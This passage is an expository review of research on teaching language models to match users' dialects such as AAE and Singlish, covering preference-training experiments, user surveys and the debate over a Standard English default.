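Kou and colleagues started each run from the released SFT checkpoint and used the released DPO recipe on 120,000 of the original preference pairs, mixed with extra pairs. In the dialect runs, each extra pair had a request in AAE or Singlish, a preferred reply in the same variety, and a rejected reply with the same content in SAE. Control runs used the same extra requests, but both replies were in standard English. The AAE translations that Barnhart and colleagues trained on could not teach a model to prefer replies in the user's dialect, because both replies in each pair were in AAE.

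The researchers also split each variety's features into two groups. The extra pairs contained features from only one group, and the table counts features from the other, so it measures whether the model learned more than the forms in those pairs.

| Extra pairs | Share of training data | Convergence ratio, dialect pairs | Convergence ratio, control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | – |
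| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.001 | – |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.047 | 0.005 |

Training on up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect. With 60,000 pairs, a number the researchers added after preregistering the smaller ones, convergence rose above the control in all four runs. The average gain was 0.043 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.058), but one run gained 0.090 and the other three gained between 0.023 and 0.030.

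The model also began to use dialect in replies to SAE requests, adding between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words, or up to about three in a 300-word answer. It used the trained features at up to nine times the user's rate in Singlish, but at less than half the user's rate in AAE. The extra pairs did not discourage dialect in replies to SAE users or overuse in Singlish, because every request was in dialect and the reply with more dialect was always preferred.

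Smaller numbers of pairs probably had no visible effect partly because DPO rewards relative changes in probability. If training raises a dialect reply's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, its implicit reward rises by as much as if the probability had gone from 0.5% to 50%, but users will still almost never see the reply. This may also explain why Oh and colleagues needed only about 1,000 pairs to change which language OLMo used with bilingual users. Their model already chose the right language for many prompts, so a modest shift was easy to see. Their pairs also made up an entire extra training round, rather than a small part of a larger dataset.

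### Pairs that also limit the dialect

To correct these side effects, Kou and colleagues designed calibrated accommodation pairs (CAP). They took the model's reply to the SAE version of a request and made two dialect versions of it. One has about as much dialect as the user's message, and the other has dialect features in every sentence.

The request about theatre tickets shows how this works. Its AAE version has three AAE features ("keep", "been canceled" and "y'all") in 46 words, or 6.5 per 100 words. Here is an invented reply in three versions:

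| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Standard | Tell your sister the budget has been cut. She keeps inviting you because she enjoys your company. You don't need any expensive plans to have fun. |
| Moderate AAE | Tell your sister the budget been cut. She keeps inviting you because she enjoys your company. You don't need no expensive plans to have fun. |
| Heavy AAE | Tell your sister the budget been cut. She keep inviting you because she enjoy your company. You don't need no expensive plans to have fun. |

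The moderate version has two features in 25 words, or 8 per 100, which is just within the method's limit of 1.25 times the user's rate. The heavy version has four. The three versions give three types of pair:

| What the pair discourages | Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of CAP pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little dialect | AAE | Moderate | Standard | 50% |
| Too much dialect | AAE | Moderate | Heavy | 25% |
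| Dialect for an SAE user | SAE | Standard | Heavy | 25% |

Kou and colleagues again added 60,000 pairs to the original 120,000 and tested the result on 300 new requests. Over three runs, convergence on the held-back features rose by 0.173 more than in the controls (0.138 to 0.207). It also rose by 0.150 for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the added pairs, though Appalachian English shares some rules with AAE. Replies to SAE users gained 0.001 dialect features per 100 words, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on a test of following precise instructions did not fall.

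CAP's main improvement was to largely confine the dialect to replies to people who had used it. Its gain is four times the 0.043 from the original dialect pairs, but that comparison overstates CAP's advantage because those pairs had a formatting fault. When the researchers rebuilt the one-sided pairs with corrected software, the gain was 0.201.

### Which pairs did the work

The researchers also removed parts of CAP one at a time, keeping the amount of training the same. All figures in the table are differences from the control runs, and the last two columns give dialect features per 100 words.

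| Training data | Runs | Gain in convergence | Dialect in replies to SAE users | Dialect after a request for Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three types of pair | 3 | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Without pairs against too much dialect | 2 | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
| Without pairs against dialect for SAE users | 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Rebuilt one-sided pairs | 2 | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |
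| SFT on the moderate replies, then DPO on control pairs | 1 | −0.001 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Without the pairs against too much dialect, convergence more than tripled, and the model kept writing heavy dialect even after being told to answer in Standard English.

More surprisingly, the gain almost vanished without the pairs that discourage dialect for SAE users, even though one would expect those pairs to reduce dialect. Perhaps they teach the model to tell the two kinds of user apart. Without them, the remaining pairs conflict, since some reward adding dialect and others reward removing it. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each variant had only two runs and the earlier runs differed so much.

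SFT on the moderate replies did not raise convergence, and it lowered the instruction-following test score by 5.9 percentage points. Kou and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from comparing replies rather than imitating them. To show this, they would have needed to measure convergence right after the SFT, because the later DPO may have undone its effect.

### The criteria that the method missed

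The researchers set five criteria for CAP before seeing any results. On OLMo-2-1B, CAP met the criteria for convergence and instruction following but missed the other three.

One of these required CAP to match the user's amount of dialect more closely than the one-sided pairs did. In Singlish, the model used the trained features at 0.79 times the user's rate, compared with 2.59 times for the one-sided pairs, but the one-sided runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. In AAE, the model used them at 0.17 times the user's rate, about the same as before. The training data were partly responsible, because many replies had too few sentences in which a rule could apply, and only 39% of the "moderate" replies came within 25% of the user's rate.

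Another criterion was whether the replies become more dialectal when the user's message does. The researchers wrote each request with two different amounts of dialect and measured the slope, which is how much the dialect in the replies changed relative to the change in the request. For Singlish, the slope was 0.19 with CAP and 3.61 with the one-sided pairs. CAP failed because the criterion required it to have the steeper slope. This was a poor criterion, since the ideal slope is 1 and a slope of 3.61 means that the model added far more dialect than the user did. But CAP's slope was also far from the ideal.

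The remaining failure, which matters most for users, is that a person who wrote in dialect could not reliably get a Standard English answer by asking for one. When the prompt ended with that request, the CAP model's replies still contained 0.68 more dialect features per 100 words than the control's.

The method also transferred poorly to a larger model. On Qwen3-8B, CAP raised convergence by only 0.017 (0.009 to 0.026), short of the 0.02 minimum the researchers had set, while the one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. They trained Qwen with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so the difference could come from the training method as well as the model. The expert panel checked 20 replies from each version of Qwen and found none exaggerated, though its members may not speak the dialects.

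### What retraining shows about the cause

DPO does not inherently favour standard English. From the same starting checkpoint and with the same settings, it produced either a model that answered everyone in Standard American English or one that partly answered in dialect, depending on which preference pairs were added.

The experiments are weaker evidence about what caused the original default. The SFT checkpoint already wrote almost no dialect, so Kou and colleagues tested how to add dialect to a model, not how a model loses it. Their training could succeed even if a lack of such training did not cause the default. A better test would start from a base model that answers in dialect, as Granite 3.3 sometimes did, and compare SFT on standard answers with SFT on dialect answers.

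The original preference data contain very few dialect requests, but collecting a few thousand more conversations with dialect speakers looks like an unpromising way to fix the default. In this experiment, even 20,000 pairs that explicitly preferred dialect replies made no visible difference. Steering a model's activations needs no retraining and has so far worked better than CAP on AAE, though only for finishing tweets.

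### What Black Americans said they want

Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour SAE answers to AAE requests, and they call for work with AAE speakers on what models should do instead. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. The respondents were 34 years old on average, 81 of them had at least some college education, and about half came from the South.

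The survey described situations such as using an assistant for work or personal tasks, contacting customer service, taking an online course, and having a model finish an email or text message. For each, participants chose whether the model should always use SAE, always use AAE, detect and match the user's variety, offer a setting to switch, or use either variety as long as the model worked.

In most answers, participants chose either SAE at all times or a setting to switch dialects. They leaned toward SAE in formal situations and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Formality seems to matter even when the model writes in the user's own voice. For autocomplete, participants preferred SAE in emails but found automatic dialect matching more acceptable in text messages.

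CAP trains a model to do what the survey calls automatic detection, which was generally not the most popular choice. People may want AAE to be available without wanting it used automatically. A manual setting is also easy to favor in a survey because it requires nothing of respondents and leaves every option open, and the study doesn't show how many people would use one.

Sandoval and colleagues also tested whether models write convincing AAE. They cut interview transcripts and tweets short and had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral finish them in AAE. Without examples, the models often refused, ignored the instruction or failed to continue the text coherently, so each prompt included two to five real samples. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated the continuations without knowing which ones people had written. Scores run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

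| Statement | Source | Human | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has features of AAE | Interviews | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| | Tweets | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| It sounds like something a Black American would say | Interviews | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | Tweets | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| It sounds like someone mocking Black speech | Interviews | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
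| | Tweets | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| It would offend me if a chatbot said it | Interviews | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |
| | Tweets | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.07 | −0.55 |

The researchers conclude that the models' AAE is about as authentic as the human text. But the models' text scored higher than the human text on AAE features and on sounding Black, which could equally mean that the models exaggerate, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Raters also found every model's text somewhat more mocking than the human text, although the difference was statistically significant only for Llama's tweets.

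A chatbot could also have a good average rating and still offend one reader in twenty. One continuation by Mixtral, with spellings such as "fo' me tuh concentrate", got the strongest possible agreement that it mocked Black speakers. The raters were also judging how a Black speaker's own sentence might continue, and they might have felt quite differently about a company's software addressing them in AAE.

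### How AAE speakers rated AAE chatbots

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) come closer to that situation. They took 100 conversations from a dataset of model-written dialogues in which the chatbot plays roles such as a doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each translated the chatbot's lines into AAE at low, medium and high strength. Students who had grown up with AAE and used it often then rated the conversations on five-point scales, with 12 students rating text and eight rating speech.

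In text, the SAE chatbot had the best average rating on every quality, including warmth, similarity to the rater and how well it seemed to understand the user. Its lead was largest for trustworthiness and how well it suited its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE increased. Raters found low and medium AAE about as inoffensive as SAE, but found high AAE more offensive.

The high setting differed from the others mainly in respelling words more often to suggest pronunciation, more than three times per turn. Finch and colleagues suspect that these respellings made the AAE look exaggerated. They had asked the models for the speech of a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man. Raters may also be used to technology that speaks SAE.

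Another problem with the design is that the researchers translated only the chatbot's lines, so the chatbot used AAE with a person writing in standard English. An AAE-speaking doctor might seem less suited to the role there than in a conversation where the patient had used AAE first. The study is therefore better evidence about chatbots that use AAE unprompted than about chatbots that match their users' dialect.

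Finch and colleagues also tested speech, comparing a standard American chatbot voice with one modeled on a recording of an African American speaker. Unlike in the text results, the African American voice was rated higher on every conversational quality, and it did best overall when speaking SAE. A little AAE also raised ratings for warmth and similarity to the rater, compared with the standard voice speaking SAE, but a lot lowered most ratings. These students apparently liked hearing a familiar accent more than reading familiar grammar, although this finding is tentative because there were only eight raters, all from one university.

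### The case for a standard default

Much of what people ask a chatbot to write is for someone else to read. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig et al., 2024) describes how people who speak close to the standard have better access to education, jobs and public office. That is unfair, but it gives an AAE speaker a practical reason to want a cover letter in SAE, and the preference for SAE in emails is consistent with this.

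Written convention is another reason. AAE is mainly spoken, although people increasingly write it in texts and on social media. Most AAE speakers read SAE all the time, and many use both. Raters in the survey study slightly agreed that the SAE radio interviews sounded like something a Black American would say. An AAE speaker who gets an SAE answer is usually reading a familiar variety, and the answer avoids spelling decisions that models often get wrong.

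Matching also requires a guess about the user. Kou and colleagues list "ain't", "y'all" and double negation as features of both AAE and Appalachian English, so a model that answered these cues in AAE would sometimes use it with a white user from Kentucky. Even when the guess was right, a Black user might resent software inferring their race from a few words. Smith and colleagues also warn of appropriation, in which institutions profit from a community's language while cutting it off from the people who created it. A company that sells a chatbot with a Black persona could be an example.

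### The case against it

Critics dispute that answering in a standard variety by default is neutral. Smith and colleagues describe Standard American English (SAE) as an abstraction that no community speaks, modelled on the norms of middle-class white men. When a chatbot answers every question in SAE, it presents that variety as the language of knowledge (they call this legitimation) and makes the others invisible (erasure). They also reject the scarcity of dialect text as an excuse, since developers decide what to collect and which filters to apply.

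A model that defaults to standard English also has to default to a particular country's standard. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), the linguist Christian Mair argues that American English is the only standard left in chatbots' formal writing. This slightly overstates the case, because recent chatbots do reproduce some of a British user's spelling. They may handle other national standards less well. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, describes a test in which ChatGPT had to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. It drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, although educated Nigerians have a formal English of their own.

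The dispute over the word "delve" suggests that a chatbot's default style can harm people who never used the chatbot. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign universities already suspected them of cheating. A *Guardian* article suggested that ChatGPT learned the word from Nigerian workers who helped to train it. Ugwuanyi found that in a large collection of online news, "delve into" was most frequent in countries such as Malaysia and India, but not in Nigeria or Ghana. News articles cannot rule out the *Guardian*'s theory, which was about business English, but the complaint about false suspicion doesn't depend on where ChatGPT learned the word.

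Critics also point to the effort of switching dialects. Sandoval and colleagues cite research by Jay Cunningham and colleagues (2024) in which AAE speakers said they felt frustrated and alienated by adapting their speech so that language technology would understand them. In an earlier test of five companies' speech recognition, the error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

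The argument about erasure is harder to test because the harm it describes would build up over many conversations. Kou and colleagues cite an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which AI suggestions pulled Indian writers toward Western styles. This is evidence that models can change how people write, but those suggestions went into the writers' own text. It is unknown whether reading replies in standard English has a similar effect on AAE speakers.

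### Replying in a dialect, understanding it and respecting the speaker

Some of these complaints would remain if chatbots answered in dialect. For example, people change how they write or speak because they fear that the machine will misunderstand them, and they would still need to do so if a model answered in AAE but misread double negatives. A model that understood AAE perfectly would remove that need, even if it answered in SAE.

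Ugwuanyi treats lower accuracy on AAE questions as an "ideological stance" against non-standard English. This merges two problems. A model can misinterpret an unfamiliar construction without being biased against the person who used it, so developers need to test for both. Training with CAP addresses neither problem because it rewards only the form of the reply, and Kou and colleagues did not test the retrained models' accuracy on dialect questions or their judgements about speakers.

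Replying in dialect may not make people feel understood. In the study by Finch and colleagues, the AAE text chatbots scored lower than the SAE chatbot on understanding the user, even though their lines were translations of the SAE chatbot's.

There is little room for reasonable disagreement that models should answer dialect speakers as accurately and respectfully as anyone else, because no speaker benefits from worse advice or a lower estimate of their intelligence. There is more room for disagreement about which variety the model should reply in, since the same AAE answer can please one speaker and insult another. The choice can also affect access. Arabic speakers who never mastered Modern Standard Arabic are worse served by a standard reply whatever they think about language politics, so the case for dialect replies is stronger in Arabic than in AAE.

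For AAE, a user-controlled setting would fit the survey results better than automatic matching. The model would not have to infer anyone's race. It may not need retraining either, because several models can already write AAE when the prompt names it, and including real examples in the prompt helps. The model would have to follow the setting in both directions, which the CAP model did not do. But many people never change a setting, so developers would still have to decide how the chatbot answers AAE speakers who have not chosen.
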